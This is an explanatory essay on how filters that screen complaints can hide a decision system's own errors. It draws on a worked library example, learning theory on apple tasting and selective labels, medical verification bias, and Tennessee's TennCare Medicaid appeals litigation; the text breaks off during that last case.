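# How automated filters on complaints can hide a system's own errors

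## How complaints correct a system, and what a filter on them does

Organisations that make decisions in bulk, such as benefits agencies, banks and software companies, find many of their mistakes because people outside report them. A claimant appeals against a refusal, a customer disputes a charge, or a user marks a chatbot's answer as wrong. Here, a complaint is any report from outside that a decision or output was wrong. The decision system is whatever produced the decision, whether a computer, an office of people or an AI model. The feedback channel is the route by which a complaint reaches someone who can change that system. Most channels carry more complaints than anyone can examine, so organisations use a filter, which is a rule, model or screening step that decides which complaints to examine and which to close.

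A complaint filter's mistakes are unusually hard to find because nobody examines a valid complaint once the filter has closed it. If the closed complaints mostly concern one fault, the organisation can repeat the same bad decision for years while its records look normal. This problem contributed to government failures in the United States, Britain, Australia, the Netherlands and India, where people often applied the filter and an automated system supplied the rules or the records. AI developers face it too, because they filter the user feedback on which they train their models and the incident reports they receive once a model is in use.

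### The correction loop

A public library, for example, might charge late fees by computer. A scanner in the returns slot logs each book, and a program bills the borrower for any book that has no log entry by its due date. Occasionally the scanner misses a book, and the program makes a wrong decision and bills a borrower who returned the book on time. The borrower writes to complain, and a clerk acts as the filter by reading the letter and deciding whether it deserves attention. If the clerk decides it does, a librarian finds the book on the shelf (the examination) and cancels the fee (the remedy). Finally, someone investigates why the log was wrong and repairs the scanner, which is a change to the system.

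Cancelling the fee corrects one case, and repairing the scanner helps every later borrower, including those who would have paid without protest. A complaint can lead to both, and lawyers have long expected the same of appeals. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) studies four Australian agencies whose decisions people can challenge before an independent tribunal. It opens with a remark by the former Chief Justice Sir Gerard Brennan to the effect that review exists both to do justice in the individual case and to improve agencies' original decisions.

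Failures in the second job are harder to notice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the lessons of tribunal rulings often reached an agency's lawyers but not the staff who make the original decisions. None of the four agencies made a point of analysing the cases it settled before a hearing, even though settlement ends about three quarters of tribunal cases at Comcare, which handles workers' compensation, and a similar share of disputes over disability support plans. A settlement can give the complainant everything they asked for without the agency learning anything from the case. The Ombudsman asked agencies to commit publicly to learning from the tribunal, and Services Australia's *Statement of Commitment learning from merits review* commits it to a legal review of every decision that the tribunal changes.

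Finding a common fault usually takes someone who sees many cases side by side. *Identifying and notifying systemic issues* (Kyrou, 2026) is by the president of the Australian tribunal, which finishes more than 65,000 cases a year. Kyrou defines a systemic issue as one that is common to a number of decisions, harms the people concerned, and comes from an agency's repeated use of the same policy, practice or reading of the law. A member of the registry staff spotted one such issue, an automated process that took people's tax refunds to pay off alleged overpayments of family benefits without checking for hardship or an existing repayment plan. Kyrou sent the government a formal notice in 2025, and a review council opened an inquiry that November.

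### Why organisations filter complaints

The most obvious reason to filter complaints is their volume. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety, received nearly 78,000 complaints from drivers in 2014, or about 330 each working day. One employee, rather than software, screened them all first. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), this screener had other duties for half the day, decided within seconds whether a complaint should go further, and passed about 10 percent to eight specialists. The rest stayed in a database that the specialists could search, but half of them told the auditors that they did not do so consistently.

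Some complaints are junk, duplicated or dishonest, and even sincere ones take staff time. Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports that some people have answered a six-page provisional decision from the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service with more than 200 pages. It also notes that chatbots help some vulnerable and neurodivergent people explain their complaints clearly, so signs of AI writing are a poor reason to close a case.

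AI has probably increased the number of complaints by making them easier to write. Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, collected monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad rise, though the evidence that AI caused it is circumstantial. Australia's financial complaints authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, 23 percent more than a year earlier, and told Capital Brief (*AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*) that some AI-written ones contained irrelevant or inaccurate material. The number of complaints examined rarely grows as fast as the number received. The European Ombudsman (2026), who handles complaints about EU institutions, reported 54 percent more complaints in 2025 than in 2024 but only 19 percent more inquiries, so inquiries per hundred complaints fell from about 18 to 14. Many of the extra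 complaints may have fallen outside the office's remit, so the drop does not prove that valid ones went unheard.

Removing the filter does not solve the problem, because overloaded examiners also miss valid complaints. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that ships with Windows and macOS, have been overloaded by both bad reports and good ones. On 1 February 2026, the project closed its bug bounty, which rewarded people for finding security flaws, because it was receiving so many junk reports. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the junk had gone by April, and the share of reports that identified a real vulnerability was back to 15 or 16 percent. But reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, and they now included detailed duplicates. In May, Stenberg counted more than one report a day, each typically long and detailed (quoted in Willison, 2026).

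So the maintainers shut the channel for all of July. One person emailed Stenberg a report anyway, and he ignored it. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He doubts that it did harm but admits that nobody knows yet. In October the project announced fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, one of high severity.

### Measuring what a filter loses

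Suppose the library receives 100 complaints in a month. Fifty are valid, meaning that a full and independent examination would uphold them. Of these, 40 come from borrowers whose books the scanner missed, and 10 from people who returned a book late and were billed twice. The clerk applies a test that closes any complaint about a book with no return entry in the log. The test closes 80 complaints and lets through 20, made up of the 10 about double bills and 10 unfounded ones.

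Forty of those 80 are wrongful rejections, meaning valid complaints that the filter closed. The detection rate, the share of valid complaints that get through, is 10 out of 50, or 20 percent. The upheld rate, the share of examined complaints that prove valid, is 10 out of 20, or 50 percent. The library knows only the upheld rate. If the scanner got worse and missed 80 books a month instead of 40, the detection rate would fall to 11 percent while the upheld rate stayed at 50 percent.

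The clerk's test fails for the same reason as the bill. Both rely on the log, so each book that the scanner misses produces a false charge and then a reason to dismiss the complaint about it. This is a shared error, meaning a mistake that the decision system and the filter both make because they use the same data, rules or model. It does more damage than the detection rate suggests. A clerk who let through one letter in five at random would also reject, on average, 40 out of 50 valid complaints. But about eight letters about the scanner would reach the librarian each month, whereas the log test lets none through. Eight books found on the shelf are enough to make someone wonder about the returns slot.

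### What "self-sealing" means

A filter is self-sealing when its wrongful rejections remove the evidence that would reveal them. This happens when the organisation learns whether a complaint is valid only by examining it, and examines only the complaints that the filter lets through. It does not require bad faith. Even the clerk who draws lots runs a self-sealing filter, since nobody counts the valid letters that were not drawn, but the letters that were drawn still reveal the broken scanner. If the filter shares the scanner's error, the scanner's fault stays hidden too. Outside evidence can still expose the error, for example if a borrower finds the missing book on the library shelf.

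The term comes from Chris Argyris, a Harvard scholar who studied how organisations prevent themselves from learning. *The Executive Mind and Double-Loop Learning* (Argyris, 1982) describes an exercise in which senior executives read what a manager, Y, had said to an older colleague about the colleague's poor work, then wrote out the conversation they would have with Y about it. Most found Y blunt and insensitive, but treated Y in much the same way. They took every defence Y offered as proof of their diagnosis. Because they never tested that diagnosis openly, they could not discover that they were provoking the defensiveness. Argyris called this a self-fulfilling prophecy that was also self-sealing, and saw the same result in 27 groups with just under 1,000 people.

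Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, applies the idea to whole organisations. An organisation learns to the extent that it finds and corrects errors, and it must also know when it cannot do so. A thermostat that switches the heating on at a set temperature corrects errors without questioning the setting, which Argyris called single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would question the setting. In the library, cancelling a fee is single-loop learning, while asking whether the log can be trusted is double-loop learning. Argyris thought that most organisations suppress double-loop learning and so learn mainly self-sealing lessons, which leave things as they are. A year after a large newspaper installed a new financial information system, some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones were hidden in the new system.

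Argyris traced the problem to people who protect themselves from blame and embarrassment. A filter can cause the same problem without that motive, through the order of the steps alone. But Argyris anticipated the shared error when he asked how a quality-control unit can monitor other units if it has the same difficulties itself.

### Blind and unwilling organisations

A filter can lose complaints without being self-sealing. Suppose the librarian draws 20 of the 80 closed letters at random each month, checks the shelves, and finds about ten of the books. From this audit sample, the library can estimate that roughly half of its rejections are wrong. The clerk's test is as bad as before, but the library now knows its approximate error rate and can decide what to do about it.

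In other places complaints arrive and nobody reads them. Police forces in England and Wales used to get monthly lists of fraud victims in their area. *Fraud*, a 2019 report by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found that one force used its list only to count the victims, not to identify those who needed support. A second inspection report, HMICFRS's *Cyber* (2019), describes a filter that held reports back, where they went unread. After an update in October 2018, the national database of fraud and cybercrime reports began quarantining many of them, in some cases because the automated system misidentified a report as malicious code. HMICFRS learned that about 9,000 reports were stuck by April 2019. Nobody had reviewed them for leads or passed them to local police, and the victims had received no confirmation that their reports had arrived. The software had at least kept the reports, so the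 police could count them, and by July the number was down to about 6,500.

Officials may also know of a fault and carry on. The fraud inspection found forces looking for reasons not to investigate. One force closed 96 percent of the cases it received from the national bureau. The Independent reported that a member of staff told the inspectors, "If there is an excuse not to investigate it, we will use it." In the United States, NHTSA discovered in November 2004 that a major maker of recreational vehicles was not reporting deaths and injuries as the law required. It opened an investigation almost ten years later, in September 2014.

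A blind organisation lacks evidence of its error, which an audit sample can supply. More measurement will change little in an unwilling organisation, which already has the evidence, unless a court, a minister or the press forces the matter. Telling the two apart requires establishing who held which information and when. The conditions can overlap, because an official who would rather not know about errors has good reason to keep a filter that hides them. An agency that carries on after an adverse ruling is also not necessarily in the wrong. In 2024 Australia's social services department openly declined to apply a tribunal's reading of the law on benefit debts while an appeal was pending, and Kyrou notes that the High Court eventually upheld the department's reading. The government cases in later sections involve both blindness and unwillingness, sometimes within one agency.

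A complaint can be lost at several points in the loop. Whoever checks its validity may compare it with the record it disputes, as the library clerk does. An official may misread the complainant's reply to a letter, or take silence for an admission. A complaint can also be filed under the wrong category. In 2003 the owner of a Saturn Ion told NHTSA that the engine had cut out three times when the driver's knee touched the keys. Contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches, more than ten years before General Motors began to recall 8.7 million cars over a faulty ignition switch. Screeners may judge the sender instead of the content, and are more tempted to when template letters arrive in bulk, as they have in disputes over American credit reports. Even when a complaint is upheld, the system may go uncorrected if nobody passes the result on to the people who run it.

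## Why a filter's own records cannot show its wrongful rejections

In the library example, the upheld rate stayed at 50 percent even when the scanner began to miss twice as many books. Every self-sealing filter has this weakness, because an organisation that never examines the complaints it closes will record the same results whether or not those complaints were valid.

### Two worlds with the same records

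Imagine an agency that receives 10,000 complaints in a year. Its filter passes 1,000 of them to examiners, who uphold 540, and closes the other 9,000. Let V be the number of valid complaints among the 10,000, d the filter's detection rate, and U the number upheld. If the examiners make no mistakes, then

U = d × V

The agency knows that U is 540, but many pairs of d and V multiply to 540. Here are two of them.

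| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Passed to examiners | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Upheld | 540 | 540 |
| Upheld rate | 54% | 54% |
| Valid complaints | 600 | 4,000 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 13.5% |
| Valid complaints among the 9,000 rejected | 60 | 3,460 |

In World A the filter works well. In World B it closes more than six valid complaints for each one that the examiners uphold. The agency sees only the top four rows, which are identical in both worlds. Any analysis of the examined cases therefore gives the same answer in both, and that answer must be wrong in at least one of them.

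More data of the same kind would not help the agency estimate V. Ten such years would give it 10,000 examined complaints and a more precise upheld rate, but V for a single year could still be anywhere from 540, if every rejection was right, to 9,540, if every rejection was wrong. The detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 5.7 to 100 percent.

To get a single figure, the agency has to assume something about the complaints it closed. If it assumes they are valid as often as the examined ones, it will estimate 4,860 wrongful rejections, but this treats the filter as no better than random selection. If it calculates the detection rate from examined cases alone, it will get 100 percent, because the filter passed every valid complaint that anyone examined.

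Trends are just as ambiguous. If the agency upholds 270 complaints the following year, either its errors or the filter's detection rate may have halved.

The agency still has the 9,000 letters, and a staff member who read them might notice that 3,000 describe the same problem. That would be a partial examination of rejected complaints, which the agency in this example does not do.

### Faults that barely show

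Filters rarely detect all faults equally well. Suppose two faults each cause 1,000 valid complaints, and the filter detects 90 percent of the complaints about the first but only 5 percent about the second. The examiners then uphold 900 complaints about the first fault and 50 about the second. The second fault causes half of the valid complaints but accounts for only about 5 percent of the upheld ones, because the number upheld for each fault is its number of valid complaints multiplied by its detection rate.

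A manager who goes by these figures will repair the first fault. Upheld complaints then fall from 950 to 50, a drop of about 95 percent, although the number of wrong decisions has only halved. Even if the second fault later causes twice as many wrong decisions, the examiners will uphold only 100 complaints, which still looks like a large improvement on 950.

When a filter shares a system's sources of error, it tends to be worst at detecting the fault most characteristic of that system. For example, a system might make 100,000 decisions and get 2,000 wrong, 500 through isolated slips and 1,500 because of a bad data source. All 2,000 people affected complain, and the filter checks each complaint by running the decision again on the same data. The slips don't recur, so the filter lets those 500 complaints through. The errors from the bad data do recur, so it closes the other 1,500. The filter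 therefore detects 25 percent of the errors.

Yet if the agency tested this filter on all 100,000 decisions, the filter would be right 98.5 percent of the time. The test is misleading because most decisions are correct, whereas every valid complaint concerns a decision that the system got wrong. The filter would also agree with the decision system in 99.5 percent of cases, which the agency could easily mistake for independent confirmation. Tennessee's Medicaid programme, the subject of the next section, checked appeals against the records they disputed.

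A filter that draws on separate data may easily detect a characteristic fault, because the fault produces many similar complaints. But if the examiners also rely on the bad data, they will reject valid complaints that the filter let through, and U will be too low.

### When the filter learns from its own results

Organisations often adjust a filter based on its results, sending more examiners to the kinds of complaint they have upheld most often. This can preserve an arbitrary initial choice about which complaints to examine.

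Suppose an agency can examine 1,000 complaints a year. It receives equal numbers about payments and identity checks, and half of each kind are valid. In the first year it happens to examine 600 payment complaints and 400 identity complaints, and it upholds 300 payment complaints and 200 identity complaints. If it divides the next year's 1,000 examinations in proportion to those results, it will again examine 600 and 400. On average the split will stay at 60/40 indefinitely, and each year's results will seem to support it. If the agency instead gives every examination to the kind with more upheld complaints, the next year it will uphold 500 payment complaints and record no valid identity complaints.

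*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves similar results for software that tells police where to patrol. In its model, one officer covers two areas and chooses between them each day by drawing a ball from an urn, red for one area and black for the other. The ball goes back into the urn, and if the officer has found a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in with it, so each discovery makes a return visit more likely.

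Even when crime is equally common in both areas, the officer's time may not settle at an even split. The long-run share is random, and its distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start. With six red balls and four black ones, the red area's share averages 60 percent, and about two times in three it ends up between 45 and 75 percent. If the crime rates differ at all, the officer eventually goes only to the area with more crime, even if a visit has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11 percent chance in the other.

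A small difference has the same effect on complaints. Suppose 10 percent of payment complaints and 11 percent of identity complaints are valid, and the agency allocates its places according to the previous round's results. Payment complaints start with 60 percent of the places and identity complaints with 40 percent, but by the fifth round identity complaints get more. After 30 rounds, payment complaints get fewer than 80 of the 1,000 places, though they still make up nearly half of all valid complaints.

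Ensign and colleagues also simulated patrols in two districts of Oakland, using estimates of drug use. Policing in proportion to those estimates would have sent an officer to the district with more drug use 56.7 percent of the time, but their model eventually sent the officer there every time. Adding reports from residents reduced the distortion, because residents report crime regardless of where the officer is. If such reports make up half the data, and residents of both districts report crime equally reliably, the model's formula sends the officer to the district with more drug use about 60 percent of the time. But the authors note that real reporting is uneven.

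Ensign and colleagues propose a remedy, which is to give a discovered crime less weight the more often police visit the area. If an officer spends 90 percent of the time in one area and 10 percent in another, the software should discard 90 percent of the crimes discovered in the first and 10 percent of those discovered in the second. The agency could make a similar correction by dividing the number of complaints upheld by the number examined. Both 300 out of 600 and 200 out of 400 come to half, so payment complaints would no longer appear to lead. Weighting cannot help with a kind of complaint that the agency never examines, because there are no results to weight.

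The agency can also see that identity complaints keep arriving even when it upholds none, at least until people give up complaining. The police in the model lack this advantage because they have no count of the crimes that nobody discovers or reports.

### Apple tasting

Researchers in several fields have studied decisions where only one kind of error is visible. Learning theorists call the problem apple tasting, after an exercise in which a learner decides whether to taste or discard each apple it is shown. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out which kind an apple was only by tasting it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gives the example of a spam filter. Users can report junk that reaches the inbox, but they seldom see the genuine messages in the spam folder.

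David Helmbold, Nick Littlestone and Philip Long first worked out what this blindness costs. They started from a learner that discovers the truth about every apple, and that tastes at most M₊ rotten apples and discards at most M₋ good ones. As Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Apple Tasting*, they showed how to convert it into a learner that discovers the truth only by tasting. Over T apples, the converted learner's expected number of mistakes is at most

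M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

If M₊ and M₋ are both 10, the original learner makes at most 20 mistakes however many apples it sees. The bound for the converted learner is about 642 mistakes in 10,000 apples and about 6,335 in a million. This bound keeps growing, but as a share of all apples it falls from 6.4 to 0.6 percent.

A learner gets this guarantee only if it sometimes tastes apples that it predicts are bad. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) describes one of the original algorithms, which tastes such an apple with probability √((m + 1)/t), where m is the number of mistakes so far and t is the number of apples tasted. After three mistakes in 400 tastings, it tries one in ten of the apples it would otherwise discard, and after three in 10,000 it tries one in fifty. The paper applies the method to a program that labels words in a text and saves money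 by consulting a human expert only when it predicts that the expert would disagree with a rule of thumb. Without the random checks, the program could never detect that it had wrongly predicted agreement.

Some problems are much harder than others under these conditions. Suppose that exactly one of many varieties of apple is good. A learner that always finds out the truth can discard everything until the good variety turns up, and makes one mistake. A learner that finds out only by tasting might discard the good variety repeatedly without knowing it, and Raman and colleagues show that even the best strategy makes a number of mistakes that grows with √T. If exactly one variety is bad instead, this second learner can taste everything until it meets that variety, and makes only one mistake. A feedback channel in which only one rare kind of complaint out of many is valid resembles the harder case,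 where one variety is good.

Raman and colleagues extended this to any set of candidate rules that contains a perfect one. The lowest achievable number of mistakes either stays constant, grows with √T, or grows in proportion to T. With full feedback the √T case does not occur. When no candidate rule is perfect, the learner's expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best available rule by at least √(LT/8) and at most 3√(LT log T), where L, the Littlestone dimension, measures the complexity of the set of rules.

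The learner can also decide without randomness which complaints to examine. It could count how often it has rejected each kind of complaint unexamined, and examine one when the count reaches √T, where T is the total number of complaints. For 10,000 complaints, that would mean one examination for every 100 unexamined rejections of a given kind. Chase and Mehalel prove that a learner without randomness can eventually bring its error rate towards zero whenever a randomised one can, but it may make more mistakes in the process. The gap is widest when even the best rule is sometimes wrong. If that rule makes about √T mistakes, then for the harder sets of rules a randomised learner's total grows roughly as √T, and a deterministic learner's as T to the power of three quarters. For 10,000 complaints, ignoring constants and logarithms, the randomised learner would make 100 mistakes and the deterministic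 one 1,000.

Agencies with a backlog can also choose which complaint to open next. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) analyses a learner with this freedom, such as a company deciding which job applicants to interview. It shows that when a perfect rule exists, the number of mistakes can grow at four possible rates instead of three. The new rate lies between constant and logarithmic, so choosing the order makes some problems easier. Others still lead to about √n mistakes in n cases.

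These results assume that an examination reveals the truth at once, that the learner may examine any item, and that the candidate rules include a good one. In *Apple Tasting Revisited*, Grant and Leslie (2021) study cases such as card fraud, where investigating a payment has a cost, and assume that the link between an item's features and its true class never changes. An agency that updates its decision system every few months cannot rely on this last assumption, because new faults may appear among kinds of complaints that it was once right to reject.

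### Selective labels

Judges who consider a defendant dangerous cannot test that belief without releasing the defendant. The court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge grants bail. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where they wanted to test whether an algorithm could predict such outcomes better than judges do. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people hope to improve.

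Detained defendants may differ from released ones with the same age, charge and criminal record, because a judge may have detained someone for a reason that is not in the file, such as their manner in court. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore avoid assuming that the two groups would have behaved alike. They use a method they call contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others.

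Suppose two judges are each randomly assigned 1,000 defendants, and one releases 900 while the other releases 700. To test an algorithm, researchers have it rank the 900 defendants the lenient judge released and remove the 200 it considers riskiest. The remaining 700 were all released, so the researchers know how many missed their court date and can compare them with the 700 the strict judge released.

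Comparing a strict judge with a lenient one is fair only if neither gets the harder cases. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the random assignment of judges as a natural experiment. A defendant whom a strict judge detained could as easily have gone before a lenient one, so a court can learn something from the difference between the judges, but nothing about the people whom even the lenient judge detained. People whom every judge would detain never appear in the data, yet many statistical corrections assume that every case had some chance of selection. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable.

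Agencies could do the same by assigning complaints at random to clerks with different standards. Suppose that, on average, 54 of every 1,000 complaints a strict clerk receives are eventually upheld, compared with 90 for a lenient clerk. Both receive the same proportion of valid complaints, so the strict clerk must be closing at least 36 valid ones per 1,000, and has a detection rate of at most 60 percent. The true rate could be far lower, because the lenient clerk also closes some complaints without examining them. If both clerks apply the same test to the same faulty log, they will reject the same letters, and comparing their results will not reveal the fault.

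Recent theory still requires assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers for the general case, in which a judge may know things that are not in the file. To get a single answer, it assumes that the recorded facts account for all relevant differences between selected and unselected cases, and that every type of case had a real chance of selection.

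An agency can reopen a closed complaint and check whether it was valid, as long as the letters and the evidence survive. If a library bills someone for a book that is on the shelf, a librarian can still go and look for it. Bail decisions can't be checked this way, because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved on release.

### Verification bias in medical tests

Doctors usually give a definitive but invasive test, such as a biopsy, only to patients whose first test looks abnormal. The first test corresponds to the complaint filter, the biopsy to the examination of a complaint, and the first test's sensitivity to the filter's detection rate. Medical statisticians call the resulting distortion in estimates of sensitivity verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes devised an early correction for it.

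Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The other 400 have normal scans, and 40 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91 percent.

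The correction scales each group up to its full size. If 50 of 75 patients with abnormal scans had cancer, about 67 of all 100 probably did. If 5 of 40 patients with normal scans had cancer, about 50 of all 400 probably did. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57 percent.

The agency in Worlds A and B cannot make this correction because it has examined none of its 9,000 rejected complaints, so the second step would require dividing zero by zero. Even a few examinations may not be enough, since the result depends heavily on a handful of missed cases. If the 40 biopsies in the example had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77 percent. It would be 87 percent with one cancer and 100 percent with none.

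Cronin and Vickers found this problem in published research. In a study of a self-administered test for cervical cancer, 122 of the 435 participants had the definitive examination. No one with a negative result was found to have the disease, and the study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one such patient would have cut the figure to 70 percent.

The correction also assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 patients with normal scans for biopsy because they looked ill, those patients were more likely to have cancer than the other 360, and the correction will exaggerate the number of missed cancers. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, recommend methods that use more of each patient's recorded details. These methods still assume that nothing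 unrecorded affected the choice, and the paper notes that nobody can test this assumption with the data at hand. More recent methods, including two in Arifin and Yusof's *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (2025), belong to a family of corrections that makes a similar assumption.

### When wrongful rejections come to light anyway

Nobody can tell World A from World B using the agency's own records as long as rejected complaints stay closed. But some people take their rejected complaints to a court, an ombudsman or a newspaper. Suppose 200 of the 9,000 people whose complaints the agency rejected appeal to an independent tribunal, and 80 win. World A is then impossible, since it contains only 60 wrongful rejections. The filter's detection rate is at most 540 out of 620, or 87 percent.

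We cannot conclude that 40 percent of all rejected complaints were valid, because people who persist may have stronger cases than those who give up, or simply more money and time. The agency also has to match each tribunal ruling to the complaint it closed, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman's findings suggest that the original decision-makers often never hear of such rulings.

A random sample of rejected complaints is more informative, because it does not depend on which complainants persist. If the agency examined 100 such complaints, it would expect to find fewer than one valid complaint in World A and about 38 in World B. An accidental breakdown of the filter could also be informative. If it sent every complaint to the examiners on an ordinary day, they would uphold about 6 percent in World A and 40 percent in World B.

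In other cases the truth emerges later. A library that counts its stock once a year will find the books that its scanner missed, and can compare them with the complaints its clerk closed. But by then the library may have charged hundreds more borrowers, and later evidence is often weaker than a proper examination. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a simple test for elbow fractures, in which patients whose test suggested a fracture were due an X-ray and the rest a telephone call after seven to ten days. The study treated the two checks as equivalent. But 181 patients in the second group had an X-ray anyway, and de Groot and colleagues used their results to correct the figures. The corrected chance that a reassuring test result was right was lower than the study had reported, and below the 97 percent target.

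## When a complaint is tested against the record it disputes: Medicaid appeals in Tennessee

Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, provides health insurance to about 1.7 million people, including low-income families, pregnant women and adults with disabilities. A computer system makes many of the decisions about who qualifies. People who lost their coverage could appeal, but TennCare gave them a hearing only if one of its lawyers decided that the appeal raised a "valid factual dispute". The lawyer decided this partly by checking the appeal against the computer system's own records.

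Thirty-five children and adults challenged this arrangement in a class action, A.M.C. v. Smith, which began in March 2020 and went to trial in November 2023. In August 2024 Judge Waverly Crenshaw decided nine of the fifteen questions before him at least partly in their favour. His decision, the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), follows individual appeals almost letter by letter, so readers can see what the computer did, what people did and what officials knew.

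### What TEDS decided, and what it got wrong

Everyone on TennCare must fit at least one of more than 40 eligibility categories, which have different income limits. TennCare rechecks most members once a year, and again when it learns of a change such as a new job. Before the pandemic it handled about 100,000 annual renewals and 200,000 other rechecks a month.

The Tennessee Eligibility Determination System, or TEDS, automated much of this work. The consulting firm Deloitte built it, and the state launched it statewide in May 2019. TEDS collects data from state and federal agencies, applies a set of rules, and can approve or end a person's coverage without anyone at TennCare making the decision. It also produces the letter announcing the result by adding stock phrases to a template. Staff still handle some cases by hand, and they made a few of the errors in the lawsuit.

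Several faults in TEDS affected current or former recipients of Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal payment to poor people who are elderly, blind or disabled. Anyone who receives SSI qualifies for TennCare automatically. Some people stay eligible after their SSI stops, such as adults disabled since their youth who move to a benefit based on a parent's work record. For months after the launch, TEDS did not reliably load the data that identify these groups. Staff could find the data elsewhere but did not always look, and TennCare did not properly load the markers for two of the groups until April 2023.

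When TennCare moved its old records into TEDS, it also put some people in the wrong household, so their letters went to the wrong address. TennCare had no way to identify these people except by relying on them to appeal or apply again.

Crenshaw found that TennCare knew about the systemic faults and was "lethargic in its response". He wrote that it could have put the repairs first, but instead let the program's decisions stand while eligible people lost coverage.

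### The path of an appeal

Members had 40 days from the date on the letter to appeal, but had to appeal within 20 days to be sure of keeping coverage in the meantime. About 70 percent appealed by phone, through a contractor's call centre. The call centre staff, who were not eligibility specialists, wrote down callers' reasons. TennCare never sent callers a copy, so most appellants did not know exactly what their appeals contained.

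TennCare's Registration Unit first checked when each appeal had arrived. Appeals that arrived within 20 days went to the Resolution Unit. For later appeals, staff looked for "good cause", which TennCare's rules define as a reason outside the person's control that made the appeal late despite reasonable efforts. They read the call notes, case notes and any documents, but did not contact the appellant. When they saw possible good cause, they passed the appeal to the Legal Review Unit for a decision. TennCare closed any appeal that was more than 40 days old and had no accepted good cause.

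The Resolution Unit could then decide in the appellant's favour. If it did not, the appeal went to the Legal Review Unit. The two sides agreed that about 70 percent of appeals ended before this step. For the rest, a lawyer applied the valid factual dispute rule, which requires the appellant to allege a mistake that would entitle them to relief if they are right about it. The lawyer judged this by reading the appeal together with the documents and notes in TEDS.

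If the lawyer found a valid dispute, TennCare scheduled a hearing before an administrative judge. If not, it wrote to the appellant asking for more facts. It closed the appeal if the appellant didn't reply, or if the lawyer read the reply and still found no valid dispute. In the closing letter, TennCare told appellants that they could take the matter to Chancery Court, a state court.

### How the test became circular

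The written rule tells the lawyer to assume that the appellant's claim is true, so it is not circular. Grusin and Edwards (2024), in *Case Explainer*, describe it as denying a hearing to anyone who cannot prove at the outset that they will win. They work for the National Health Law Program, which helped represent the plaintiffs, and their description overstates the written rule, which requires only an allegation.

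But the allegation had to be specific, and many people could not make one because they did not know what TEDS had got wrong. TennCare told people in its letters that they did not qualify and that it had looked at the facts, but it did not list those facts. Until December 2022, the only legal reference in the letters was to a 95-page set of rules. Someone who received such a letter could often say little more than "I still qualify". The lawyer then had to look in TEDS for the substance of the dispute, and could not find it there if the error was that information was missing.

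It is circular to test a complaint's validity against the record it disputes. The reviewer and the record then share the same error, as the library clerk and the scanner log did, although TennCare's lawyers could have consulted other sources.

Carlissa Caudill, who has advanced lung disease, was receiving SSI and so qualified automatically for TennCare. In May 2019 TennCare warned her that her coverage would end because she did not belong to any group it covered. She appealed by phone in June. She also returned a questionnaire, which had no question about SSI, and wrote about her illnesses in the margin. At the end of July, TennCare wrote to ask what mistake she thought it had made. On 6 September it closed her appeal under the valid factual dispute rule, saying she had not supplied the facts it needed, and ended her coverage.

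Caudill called the same day, and the call centre suggested that she apply again. She applied twice, and TennCare turned her down both times for the same reason. On 17 October her lawyers at the Tennessee Justice Center, a legal charity, wrote to tell TennCare that she received SSI. TennCare checked, confirmed this on 6 November, and restored her coverage from the date it had ended. For two months she had avoided treatment because she could not pay for it.

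Caudill's lawyers named the one fact that TEDS had missed, which TennCare could then verify. They made no new legal argument. Her experience and others like it led TennCare in 2020 to begin asking the Social Security Administration to confirm that a person's SSI had stopped before denying coverage on that basis. This check went back to the source of the data, so a complaint about SSI was no longer tested only against the record it disputed. TennCare did not add questions about past SSI to its own forms until September 2023.

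Samantha Turner came closer to identifying the error in her case. In June 2019 TennCare refused to cover her son Jackson and moved to end her daughter Annaleigh's coverage, on the grounds that the family had not answered a request for information. It kept covering Turner, her husband and their baby. The real cause was a defect in TEDS, which should have automatically given the children temporary coverage when it gave it to their parents. Turner appealed by phone for both children and said that the request had never arrived. Asked for her reasons, she replied, "I don't know what you want me to say, we're eligible." She added that if she, her husband and one child qualified, the other two should as well.

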